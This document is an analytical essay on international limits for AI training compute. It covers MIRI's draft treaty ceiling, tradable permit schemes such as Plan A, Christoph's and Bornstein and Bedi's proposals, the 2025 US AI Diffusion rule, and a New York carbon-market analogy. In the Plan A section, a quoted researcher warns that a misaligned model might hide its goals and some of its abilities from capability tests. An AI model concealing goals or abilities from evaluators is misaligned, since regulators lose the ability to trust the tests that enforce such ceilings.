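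Research limits are much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because ideas don't need a power supply. The authors concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. The draft therefore also allows the ceiling to change. The head of the technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto, so either could keep the ceiling where it is while algorithms improve.

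The pace of research also matters in a dispute over the 16-chip limit. A reader of the proposal objected that 16 H100s running at half their rated speed would need 1,981 years to match the largest known training run, 5×10^26 FLOP. Since models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested a limit that would keep unmonitored developers about 50 years from the frontier. With an allowance for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, that limit came to 64 chips. The MIRI team replied that the disagreement was mostly about the target, because the treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP rather than 5×10^26. It added that newer low-precision training roughly doubles the speed of an H100. On the team's assumptions, 16 chips would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in two years and 64 chips would reach it in six months.

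The reply is convincing for anyone who accepts the 10^24 ceiling, but it doesn't answer a reader who wants a higher one. Algorithms that improve threefold each year improve tenfold in about two years, so the reader's calculation that 64 chips would keep developers 50 years from the frontier holds only if the research limits work almost perfectly.

### If countries could trade below the ceiling

Negotiators would have to add a cap on total compute before countries or companies could trade the compute they use below the MIRI ceiling. The draft has no such cap, so a country may own any number of chips in monitored facilities, use them to serve existing models and carry out as many permitted runs as it likes.

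With a ceiling as low as 10^24, a market would have little influence on who trains the largest models. On the assumptions used earlier, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could complete between 8,000 and 19,000 maximum-size runs a year, and many universities could afford one. Companies would buy allowances mostly to serve customers and run experiments. Trade would still move compute to the most valuable of those uses, but it could not recover the value of the large runs that the agreement forbids. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities and imposes costs on industry.

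A company that bought many allowances could still pull ahead by running more experiments, so trading would put more weight on the research limits.

If a country buys allowances from another state and builds data centres to use them, it also gains the means to break the treaty quickly. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 can complete a frontier-scale training run in weeks, which leaves other governments little time to react. The draft requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before anyone moves AI chips, even within a country. A trading system should keep this rule and treat an allowance as permission to use compute, not to import chips. The buyer could instead rent chips in the seller's country.

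Several of the draft's checks could support a register of allowances, though each has a gap:

| Check in the MIRI draft | What it offers a register | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, updated every 90 days | The most compute each site could have used | The customers who rent the chips |
| Approval of chip transfers and tracking of new chips | An up-to-date inventory | Sales of cloud computing time |
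| Continuous monitoring of chip use | Evidence of how much compute a site used | A separate total for each user |
| Approval of runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer and size of each run | Inference and smaller runs |

The missing customers matter most, because an inventory of chips would credit cloud providers with the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from them. The small clusters outside the inventory matter much less. A cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed all year performs about 5×10^23 FLOP, and OpenAI alone has more than 100,000 times that capacity. Military and intelligence data centres could be a larger gap. The draft permits lighter inspections there, which may be enough to rule out a forbidden training run but not to measure everything the chips do.

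Measuring total use requires a very different level of precision from ruling out a single large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips do, and inspectors verify the record, for instance by re-running some of the declared work. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. An allowance register would need something close to this.

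At rated speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors relying on the record alone would have to account for more than 99.96% of them to rule out one illegal run. If they could account for only 99%, the other 1% would be enough for 31 such runs. Under an aggregate cap, the same gap would cause an error of at most 1% in the data centre's total. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be far easier to verify this way, because a violation would take more than 3% of the data centre's year.

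Besides checking records, inspectors could rely on limits on the connections between groups of chips, an approach Scher and Thiergart favour. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but external links too slow for large-scale training. The group could still serve a text model to customers. This would help enforce the ceiling, but it wouldn't reveal how many allowances a customer had used. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart review needed years of development in 2024, though they argue that giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

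A register would also have to keep two counts. For the aggregate cap, it should count each operation once, in the period when a chip performs it, and assign it to whoever used the chip. For the ceiling, it would have to keep a running total for each model that includes earlier training and perhaps the models it learned from. If ten companies fine-tune the same base model, the compute used to train the base model counts toward all ten models' totals, but the original developer should have to surrender allowances for it only once.

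## Tradable compute permits proposed in 2026

MIRI's draft limits training runs but does not include tradable permits. Three proposals from 2026 start instead with permits that companies can buy and sell. One is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China. The other two are Christoph's permits for high-stakes training runs and Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for running finished models.

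| Proposal | What the cap covers | What companies trade | What limits the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Robots and AI chips in each country | Permits for robots and compute | A shared ceiling on what models can do |
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Permits for that compute | The total number of permits |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used to serve customers | Allowances for that power | Nothing |

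### Plan A: a cap on chips and a ceiling on capabilities

Plan A is the most similar published proposal to the two-tier design. Larsen, Dean and their four co-authors call it a recommendation rather than a prediction, although they try to predict what would happen if governments carried it out. In the scenario, AI and robots take over so much work in the early 2030s that governments find the speed of economic growth destabilising and cap the production of robots and compute at fourfold growth a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, quotes the main figures. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and companies are so short of both that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

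Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the cap-and-trade scheme isn't among the plan's core principles. But the permit auctions fund a dividend for citizens, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. At $200,000 each, 80 million robot permits would bring in $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of roughly 350 million Americans. The same review gives the dividend for 2032 as $45,000, so robot permits alone could pay for it if companies had to buy them again every year. Other accounts give different amounts, perhaps because the scenario has changed. It came out on 9 July 2026, and its authors were still correcting it in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*.

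A cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents would do almost nothing to limit the largest training run. The cap is about 3,000 times the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Under the assumptions used earlier, using that much capacity for a year would allow a single run at least 47,000 times as large as Grok 4's.

The limit on models is separate. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China raise together at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at the level of top human experts, and the pause can last as long as researchers need to make more powerful systems safe. A company that wins more permits at auction can run more copies of its model, but it may not train a smarter one. Alexander also mentions a compute ceiling that applies to all companies alike in *AI Chip Regulation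 Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so the plan may also restrict each company's compute.

Under Plan A, data centres that train models publish their activity, including the size of their runs, while those that serve customers keep customers' activity private. Inspectors verify that no training takes place in the private centres. If the verification works, a developer can't buy permits to serve customers and then secretly use the chips for a larger training run.

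A ceiling on capabilities has a large advantage over a ceiling in FLOP because better algorithms don't loosen it. But nobody can test a model before training it, which is why MIRI chose FLOP instead. The scenario reduces the risk of a model exceeding the ceiling by approaching the final level in small steps over several years. The tests also have to be reliable. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned model might hide its goals until it no longer needs to, and a model able to do that might also hide some of its abilities.

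Governments could combine the two kinds of ceiling. A FLOP limit slightly above the largest run whose results they have studied would stop a developer from jumping to a much larger one. Plan A's public records of run sizes would supply most of the data needed.

Combining a growing cap with a fixed ceiling creates another danger. At fourfold growth a year, the number of chips rises 64-fold in three years and about a thousandfold in five. If the deal then collapses, developers can race with far more compute than they had when the deal began. The researcher Tom Davidson has raised this problem, and the proposal's response is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side could destroy the chips the other had built since the deal, either with a remote kill switch or by attacking data centres located in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. The reviewer in *Plan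 A by AI 2040* is less sure that a faster race would be more dangerous, since by then researchers would also know more about how to align AI.

### Who ends up with the permits

An auction gives permits to the highest bidders, and the ceiling does not stop the leading company from being one of them. The leading company is like firm A in the case where A could split its compute without loss. The ceiling shrank A's largest run, but A still used 60% of the compute.

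Plan A relies on other measures to spread AI among more companies. Developers must publish their algorithms, so that anyone with similar compute can build a similar model, and middle powers receive a share of compute for joining. Alexander reports the authors' prediction that in 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. If there are exactly ten, including the leader, the leader has between 10% and 31% of their combined total. OpenAI's share among the five leading developers was about 28%, so the prediction allows for a leader just as dominant, though with more competitors close behind.

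The models would be much more alike than they are today, because the ceiling prevents the leader from using its extra compute to train a more capable model. Alexander is less confident than the authors that governments would adopt the whole package. Plan A also bans new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and he worries that a less idealistic government could enact the ban without the duty to publish algorithms.

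Consumer electronics have a separate rule. Phones and laptops are exempt at first, but if their production were heading for about twice today's level, governments might cap it and let companies trade permits. Chips redesigned so that they can't train AI would remain unlimited, so companies would need permits only for hardware that could help someone exceed the ceiling on training runs. Applied to data centres, the same rule would exempt chips that can run models for customers but can't take part in large training runs, unless the regulator also wanted to limit how many copies of a model companies run.

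### Dividing the caps between countries

Each government in Plan A regulates its own companies, while the others check what it does. This suggests that companies trade within national markets and that the national caps stay fixed.

A good reason to keep the markets apart is that the growth limits are partly meant to stop either power from outgrowing the other. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. In ten years, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's. If American companies could buy Chinese permits, they could cause the shift that the caps are supposed to prevent.

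But without trade between countries, how the caps are divided matters much more. In the four-firm example, the starting allocation did not affect who used the compute, because firms could correct it by trading. A country whose cap was too small would have to keep it until the next negotiation.

The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects a cap on robots to be the hardest part of the deal and sees no obvious formula for it. A cap in proportion to population would reduce China's lead over the United States. The United States would object to a cap based on the number of robots each country already has. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer therefore suggests leaving robots out of the main deal and adding a cap a year or two later.

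A similar dispute concerns AI itself. Two commentators quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubt that China would accept a permanent American lead, and one of them also expects the United States to insist on keeping it. The post responds that the scenario rebalances some shares, such as those of robots, and that other agreements have looked impossible until the pressure for them became strong enough. Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind.

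Equal limits on capabilities are easier to offer than equal limits on compute. Both countries can accept the same ceiling on models without giving up any chips, whereas equal national caps on compute would require the United States to hold its compute steady while China caught up. Kokotajlo now favours postponing the problem by having the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. His nearer-term suggestions include a limit on the share of compute that companies may use for research.

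### Who decides when the ceiling moves

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A lacks any procedure for settling disagreements between governments. For example, in the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators consider the work safe and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until China gives way. In general, a training practice becomes illegal if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe. According to the critique, international agreements are supposed to replace such contests with rules, especially if each side can destroy the other's data centres when talks fail.

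Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. Even without it, he said, transparency and the threat of compute destruction would improve on the present situation. The critic answered that the missing rules would make governments less willing to sign, because they would accept a definite danger to their economies to avoid an uncertain one.

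The critic's point is especially important for a ceiling on capabilities. If governments disagree about whether a new model exceeds the ceiling, they have to interpret test results, and each has an interest in approving its own companies' models. If the ceiling is in FLOP, they can still disagree about the right number, but the old number remains in force until they choose a new one. They also have to decide what counts as a run, as the MIRI draft shows, but they can settle most of that before anyone trains a disputed model.

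A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch announcement illustrated the difficulty of oversight with a hypothetical case. An Indian company publishes a vague description of a new training dataset, and its model becomes subtly smarter without doing better on standard tests. The American regulator has 200 employees and many other complaints. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, several rivals have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter guessed that such oversight would slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments far more to control chips and the factories that make them.

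Another commenter proposed a version of the plan that heavily restricts the supply of compute but lets algorithms improve, and estimated that it could gain 15 to 30 years. This would be a strict cap on total compute with little or no limit on single runs. It is simpler to enforce, but a developer could still put all its compute into one run.

Another comment was that each government could gain an advantage by cheating and building a model slightly more powerful than the agreed limit. If both governments became more worried about AI, they would set a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it. Fear of AI may help countries agree on a limit, but they need inspections to enforce it.

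### Permits for high-stakes runs

Christoph's market covers much less than Plan A's. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, then cap the total compute available for them. Developers would need permits in proportion to the compute they used. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than compliance, and auction revenue could help poorer countries build their own capacity to audit AI.

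Under Christoph's scheme, developers would not need permits to serve customers or do small experiments, so every permit a company used would go into a large run. In Plan A, by contrast, a company may buy permits for many harmless reasons. Nothing in Christoph's scheme prevents a company from using all its permits on one run, so if the regulator issued permits for 10^27 FLOP a year, the largest legal run would be 10^27 FLOP.

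The threshold does give developers some reason to keep runs small. If it were 10^26 FLOP, five runs of 9×10^25 would require no permits, while one run of 4.5×10^26, the same total, would require permits for all of its compute. Christoph lists the splitting of workloads as a problem the regulator would have to solve, but it is a problem only if the pieces add up to one powerful model. If they remain five separate smaller models, the threshold has discouraged a large run, as a ceiling is meant to do.

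Christoph's safety multiplier, which works much like the rule that banks must hold more capital against riskier loans, also means that the number of permits does not fix the total amount of compute. Suppose there are 100 permits, each covering one unit of compute at a multiplier of one. If every developer has a multiplier of 0.8, the permits cover 125 units. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 could buy all of them and carry out a run of 200 units. The scheme therefore caps risk as the evaluators measure it, and the largest run can exceed the nominal cap on compute. The regulator may want this if the evaluations are good enough.

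### Turning the multiplier into a trading ratio

A regulator could instead base the multiplier on the size of the run. Christoph does not propose this, but it would turn his multiplier into a trading ratio for large runs. The table below compares three such rules with a fixed ceiling, first with 100 permits and then with 400.

| Rule | Permits for a run of 10 / 20 / 40 units | Largest run with all 100 permits | Largest run with all 400 permits |
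|---|---|---|---|
| One permit per unit | 10 / 20 / 40 | 100 | 400 |
| Two permits for each unit above 10 | 10 / 30 / 70 | 55 | 205 |
| Above 10 units, a multiplier of size ÷ 10 | 10 / 40 / 160 | 32 | 63 |
| Fixed ceiling of 30 units | 10 / 20 / forbidden | 30 | 30 |

Under the third rule, a run of 20 units has a multiplier of 2 and needs 40 permits, while a run of 40 units has a multiplier of 4 and needs 160. With only 100 permits in total, no run can exceed about 32 units. A steep ratio can therefore work almost like a fixed ceiling, but only while permits are scarce. If the regulator issues four times as many, as Plan A would each year, the largest possible run doubles under the third rule and nearly quadruples under the second. Larger runs could also become possible if companies saved permits for several years and used them together, whereas the fixed ceiling would stay the same in both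 cases.

The multiplier could also depend on how much compute the holder uses in total. Suppose a company needs two permits for each unit beyond its first 20. Firm A in the earlier example started with 25 permits and wanted to use 60 units. It would need 20 permits for the first 20 units and 80 for the other 40, so it would have to buy every permit in the market. Splitting its work into several small runs would reduce the number of permits A needs under a multiplier based on run size, but not under this one. A could still avoid the multiplier by setting up three subsidiaries that use 20 units each, unless the regulator added their compute together.

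Under an ordinary trading ratio of two to one, A could use its original 25 permits at face value but would have to give up another 70 for the remaining 35 units. In either form, the regulator has to guess how much the leader would pay. For instance, holding A's single run at 45 units would require a multiplier of at least 1.6 beyond that point, because another unit is worth 55 to A and a permit costs 35.

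A low safety multiplier could cancel the size multiplier's restraint on large runs. A developer with a safety multiplier of 0.5 and a size multiplier of 2 would need one permit per unit, the same as with no multipliers. A regulator that wanted to cap run size for all developers, whatever their safety record, would have to set the cap separately.

### Allowances that leave training alone

Bornstein and Bedi would limit the compute that companies use to serve customers, which they measure by the power it consumes. Besides helping smaller companies, the proposal is meant to reduce emissions. Each company i receives free allowances according to the formula

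A_i = O_i × B × C_i

where O_i is the number of FLOP it uses, perhaps averaged over two years, and B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. C_i is an adjustment factor, normally one. A regulator could lower it for companies that use dirty energy, broke the rules in the previous year or behave like monopolists. Companies can sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

Suppose the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of compute. A large company that uses 1,000 units of compute receives 900 allowances but needs 1,000, because its systems use a full unit of power for each unit of compute. A small company that uses 100 units of compute receives 90 allowances but needs only 80, because its systems are more efficient. It sells the other 10 to the large company, which is still 90 short and has to improve its efficiency or serve fewer customers.

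The large company receives ten times as many allowances as the small one because it already uses ten times as much compute. Bornstein and Bedi defend this by arguing that equal shares would force a company like OpenAI to turn away existing users. They would give the allowances away for free to discourage companies from moving abroad. But the formula does not fix the total number of allowances. If all companies double their compute and the benchmark stays the same, they eventually receive twice as many allowances, so the scheme is closer to an efficiency standard than to an aggregate cap.

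The paper does prove that companies would use less compute, under simple assumptions. A company's losses from poor performance fall as x^(−k) when it uses x FLOP, and each FLOP costs it a. Without a market, it does best with

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If an allowance for one more FLOP costs b, the best choice falls to

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and an allowance price three times the ordinary cost of a FLOP, for example, the company uses half as much compute. The number of free allowances does not appear in the second formula, so it affects how many allowances the company buys or sells but not how much compute it uses, as in Montgomery's model. The proof assumes a positive allowance price, though. If the regulator hands out more allowances than companies need, the price drops to zero, much as the carbon price crashed in the early years of the EU's emissions trading system, and companies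 no longer reduce their compute use.

Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they fear a limit would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. They add that serving customers brings in most of the revenue and accounts for much of the pollution. Those are sensible reasons for an environmental policy, but the exemption leaves even the largest training run unrestricted. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that training a leading model takes nearly 10^27 FLOP, about as much as OpenAI uses in a year to answer its users' prompts, but the scheme would cover only the compute used for prompts.

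The cap applies only to consumer use, so it could encourage larger training runs. A company that runs short of allowances has chips it can't use for customers, and it may use them for training, which needs no permit. The cap would also not cover the text a developer generates to train its next model, or the copies of a model that work on the developer's own research.

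## Chip limits by country and by company: the US AI Diffusion rule of 2025

Plan A's national chip caps are only a proposal, but the United States briefly had country limits in law. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology, wrote it. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The rule therefore offers almost no evidence of how companies behave under such limits, but its text shows how a government would write them.

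The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused the chips. The remaining countries, more than 120 according to PYMNTS's *Data Centers, AI Rules, Chip Limits and OpenAI Talks Policy*, fell into a middle tier with limits on how many chips they could buy.

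BIS counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800. For the middle tier, the limits were:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for each country, for 2025 to 2027 as a whole | 50,000 |
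| Approved national companies | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, for each company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved global companies | A share of the company's own total | Depends on the company |

BIS would normally approve ordinary licences until a country reached its allocation, then refuse them. It could double the allocation for a government that promised to protect the chips. Chips owned by approved national companies did not count towards the allocation, and a country could host several such companies. A country with three of them could have had more than a million H100s by 2027, so the 50,000 figure was much less restrictive than it looks.

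The limits for national companies were meant to stay about 12 months behind the clusters that BIS expected frontier developers to need. In the last quarter of 2026, the limit would have been 270,000 H100s, 2.7 times the figure a year earlier. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, over five times as much. At the growth rate in BIS's schedule, the limit would take more than a year and a half to reach that size. BIS planned to review later allocations annually, and a regulator that sets limits as numbers of chips has to keep reviewing them as the frontier moves.

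Countries could not trade their allocations. Malta and India each had an allocation of 50,000 chips, and Malta could not sell the part it didn't need to India. Customers in India could still rent chips abroad for most purposes, which would have recovered some of the lost gains from trade.

### Location limits for the largest companies

Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. This would have let cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep investing abroad without a separate licence for each project (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In return, an approved company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power in the middle tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

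Suppose an American cloud company owns a million H100s. It could place them as follows:

| Location | Most it could place there |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,000,000 |
| All other countries together | 500,000 |
| The whole middle tier | 250,000 |
| Any one middle-tier country | 70,000 |

The company could keep 70,000 chips in Brazil and none in India, or the reverse. It could also move chips between countries with 60 days' notice to BIS, which could object. But to use its full 25%, it would have to place chips in at least four middle-tier countries, since three could hold only 210,000.

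The limits would grow with the company. Once it had 70,000 chips in Brazil, it could add one more there for about every 13 it added elsewhere. BIS did not have to predict how large the company would become, although it did have to make that prediction for national companies.

A weakness of the 7% limit is that it applied to each company separately. Four companies of this size could together place 280,000 chips in Brazil, and one developer could rent them all. But if each American company puts at most 7% of its chips in Brazil and at least 50% at home, their combined total in Brazil can't exceed 14% of their total at home, however many companies there are.

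### Chip limits and run limits

A limit on chips restricts how fast a country can train a model, but a slower cluster can run for longer. On the assumptions used earlier, 50,000 H100s perform between 2×10^26 and 5×10^26 FLOP in a year. A country that put its whole ordinary allocation into one data centre could at best train a model with about as much compute as Grok 4 in that time. There was no limit inside the United States, so the cloud company in the example could put all its million chips into a single run and, after a year, have a model trained with 9 to 22 times as much compute as Grok 4.

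However, the rule's conditions for approved companies did limit training runs. These companies needed permission from BIS to use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not publish) in the middle tier. They also needed permission to rent out chips for such a run, even chips in the United States, to a customer based outside the 19 favoured countries. The limit mattered because a national company with 320,000 H100s in 2027 could have reached 10^26 FLOP in only 10 to 24 days.

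For those foreign customers, the result would have been close to a two-tier regime. They could have rented as much compute as the cloud companies would sell them, but they would have needed BIS's permission to use it for a larger closed model. The regime would have lacked an aggregate cap and an equivalent limit on American developers.

BIS wrote several exceptions into this run limit:

- The count included fine-tuning but left out the work of collecting and curating training data.
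- Approved companies could fine-tune a larger model in the middle tier with up to 25% of its original training compute. For a model trained at home with 4×10^26 FLOP, that would permit another 10^26 abroad.
- The limit did not apply to a closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model.

Under the last exception, a developer anywhere could raise the limit by publishing a sufficiently powerful model. This made sense for export control, because there is little point in protecting abilities that anyone can download. It would be a strange feature in a treaty that caps the size of training runs, because the first violation could loosen the limit for everyone else.

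The ban covered training a model "in whole or in part", so a customer could not lawfully divide one run among three cloud companies. But a company that saw only a third of the run might not realise that the work was part of a larger run. A per-run limit in a compute market would have the same problem unless the regulator combined the companies' records.

### Identifying the holder

A company can easily evade a per-company limit if each of its subsidiaries gets a separate limit. A buyer with ten subsidiaries, for example, could place ten small orders and obtain 17,000 H100s without a licence. The rule prevented this by treating the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, as the buyer. For the location limits, it also counted the chips of a company, its parents and its subsidiaries together.

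BIS also considered where a company's parent was headquartered. A German subsidiary of a Chinese company did not qualify for Germany's treatment, even if the chips never left Germany. BIS justified this by citing reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips.

Approved companies had to report their chips twice a year, facility by facility, for the whole corporate group. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. Companies also had to disclose investors from arms-embargoed countries with stakes above 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, and to combine the stakes of investors who acted together. (Publicly traded companies could ignore smaller stakes too, but private companies had to report them all.)

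A compute market that charged large holders more would need rules like these to stop firm A from splitting its work among subsidiaries, as it could in the earlier example. Fishing quota regulators use affiliate rules for much the same purpose.

A limit set as a share of a company's own total rises as that total grows. A company with 500,000 chips could place 35,000 in Brazil. If it merged with another company that had 500,000 chips, all in the United States, the merged group could place 70,000 there. Companies may therefore want regulators to count more of their affiliates under a location share, whereas they want fewer counted under a holding limit. A definition of affiliates that works for one type of limit may need additional checks for the other.

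The location shares applied to the owners of chips, so they would not have covered developers such as OpenAI that rent theirs. BIS dealt with renters separately, through the conditions on renting out chips for large runs. A regulator of compute allowances would do better to start with whoever uses the compute, then apply the parent-company test to that user. A test based on majority ownership would still treat a developer as independent of a cloud company that owns 30% of it and supplies nearly all its compute. To cover such cases, the law would have to set a lower threshold or also count control through contracts.

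### Objections and repeal

Nvidia objected in January 2025 that the rule would hold back innovation and weaken American competitiveness. The European Commission objected to the restrictions on some EU members. Only 10 of the EU's 27 countries were on the favoured list. The others, including Poland and Portugal, had the same ordinary allocation as India. The rule provoked a backlash from allies, according to the Center for a New American Security (2025). Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, warned that relying heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage them to look for suppliers outside the United States.

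BIS defended the rule mainly as protection against theft and diversion. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them indefinitely, and BIS considered some risk unavoidable even in a friendly country with good export controls. It also wanted time to study each generation of models and develop protections before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world.

The rule also had a commercial and strategic purpose. Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* that it was meant to concentrate frontier training in the United States and trusted countries, and to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. Egan criticizes a mainly protectionist approach, but she too wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies.

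The rule is a poor model for a treaty meant to prevent concentration, because it restricted concentration in Brazil or India while encouraging it in the United States. The location shares could work just as well for a different purpose, but middle-tier governments would be more likely to accept a run limit if it also applied to American developers.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*). BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The same day, BIS issued guidance on chips used to train AI models, preventing diversion, and advanced Chinese chips (Akin, *BIS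 Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025).

The administration then turned to individual deals. Egan describes an agreement that month to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the ordinary country allocation would have allowed in three years. Saudi Arabia's deal included more than $80 billion in cross-border AI investment. In July, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, from hardware to applications, subject to existing export controls, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for some advanced chips for China case by case, but still limited the quantity by tying the amount China could receive to American purchases of the same chip.

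Individual deals let the US government give more compute to the countries that want it most or offer the most in return, which it could not do with uniform allocations. But each deal needs its own safeguards. Egan supports the Gulf partnerships as long as they do not let the Emirates or Saudi Arabia overtake the United States in AI compute. The location shares would have prevented this for data centres owned by American cloud companies, whatever the size of the deal.

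## Limits on each power plant within a carbon market: New York's proposed design

Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a power plant that burns gas or oil also releases fine particles, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which harm people nearby. The owner of an old plant that would be expensive to clean up can buy carbon allowances and keep running it. The state still meets its carbon cap, but the plant's neighbours breathe as much pollution as before. A compute market has the same problem with very large training runs.

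New York has considered dealing with this by giving each power plant its own limit. Its Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 required the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below their 1990 level by 2030 without placing a disproportionate burden on disadvantaged communities. The state identifies these communities using 44 measures, including pollution, climate risk, income and health. In December 2023, state agencies outlined a carbon market for the whole economy and said they might add plant limits, which the environment department would administer outside the market.

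### Three versions of 2030

Krupnick, Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Justice in New York State Cap-Trade-and-Invest*, modelled how such a design would work. The study was a joint project of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and the New York City Environmental Justice Alliance, a network of neighbourhood groups. It compared three versions of the year 2030:

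- No programme: only existing policies apply, including the state's clean energy mandates.
- Full trading: power plants, homes and road transport share a cap of 82.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and allowances go to whoever will pay most for them.
- Restricted trading: the total cap is the same, but each power plant has its own limit, each sector has its own cap, and sectors can't trade with one another.

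The plant limits required every plant to cut its emissions by 40% between 1990 and 2030, the same rate as the whole economy. The model had no plant data for 1990, so the modelers converted the target into a cut from 2016, using statewide emissions to estimate how much of the reduction had already happened. By 2016, the power sector had made most of its cut and needed another 12% to meet the target.

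Because each limit depends on a plant's own past emissions, the largest polluter in 2016 keeps the highest limit. A similar compute rule would cap each developer's runs based on its own past runs, which would protect the leader's advantage in a way that a uniform per-run ceiling does not. It is also unclear what limit a newcomer with no past runs would get. In the model, nobody builds a new gas plant once the limits apply.

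### What the plant limits changed

Both trading cases have the same total cap, so they cut greenhouse gas emissions by a similar amount, to about 22% below the level with no programme. They differ in where the cuts happen. The table shows how much plants reduce their direct emissions of fine particles between 2016 and 2030. "Near" means within a mile of a disadvantaged community. More than two-thirds of the plants are that close.

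| Cut in fine particles | No programme | Full trading | Sector limits only | Sector and plant limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plant, near | 49.1% | 78.1% | 80.0% | 88.8% |
| Average plant, elsewhere | 62.2% | 87.0% | 85.6% | 87.1% |
| All plants together, near | 75.6% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| All plants together, elsewhere | 80.3% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.5% |

The study's main finding is that plant limits raise the average cut at plants near disadvantaged communities from 80% to 89%. But the cut in total particles from those plants rises only from 89.5% to 90.9%. The two measures differ because the average counts every plant equally, whatever its size. Suppose a large plant cuts its emissions from 1,000 to 50 and a small one from 10 to 9. The average cut is 52.5%. If a limit forces the small plant down to 5, the average rises to 72.5%, but the total cut rises only from 94.2% to 94.6%.

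Some of that small improvement also only offsets a negative effect of the sector limits. The cap for power plants was set fairly loose to keep electricity cheap, so plants near disadvantaged communities cut their particle emissions by 89.5%, compared with 90.4% under full trading. Together, the sector and plant limits improve the total cut near these communities by only half a percentage point over full trading.

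That doesn't make the plant limits useless. They target the few plants that would otherwise lag far behind, and someone who lives beside one of them cares little about the statewide total. The limits reduced particle emissions near disadvantaged communities by a net 44,000 pounds a year, or about 20 tonnes. (The original report mistakenly gave this figure in tons, an error corrected in the web version, Resources for the Future's *Prioritizing Justice in New York State Cap-Trade-and-Invest*.)

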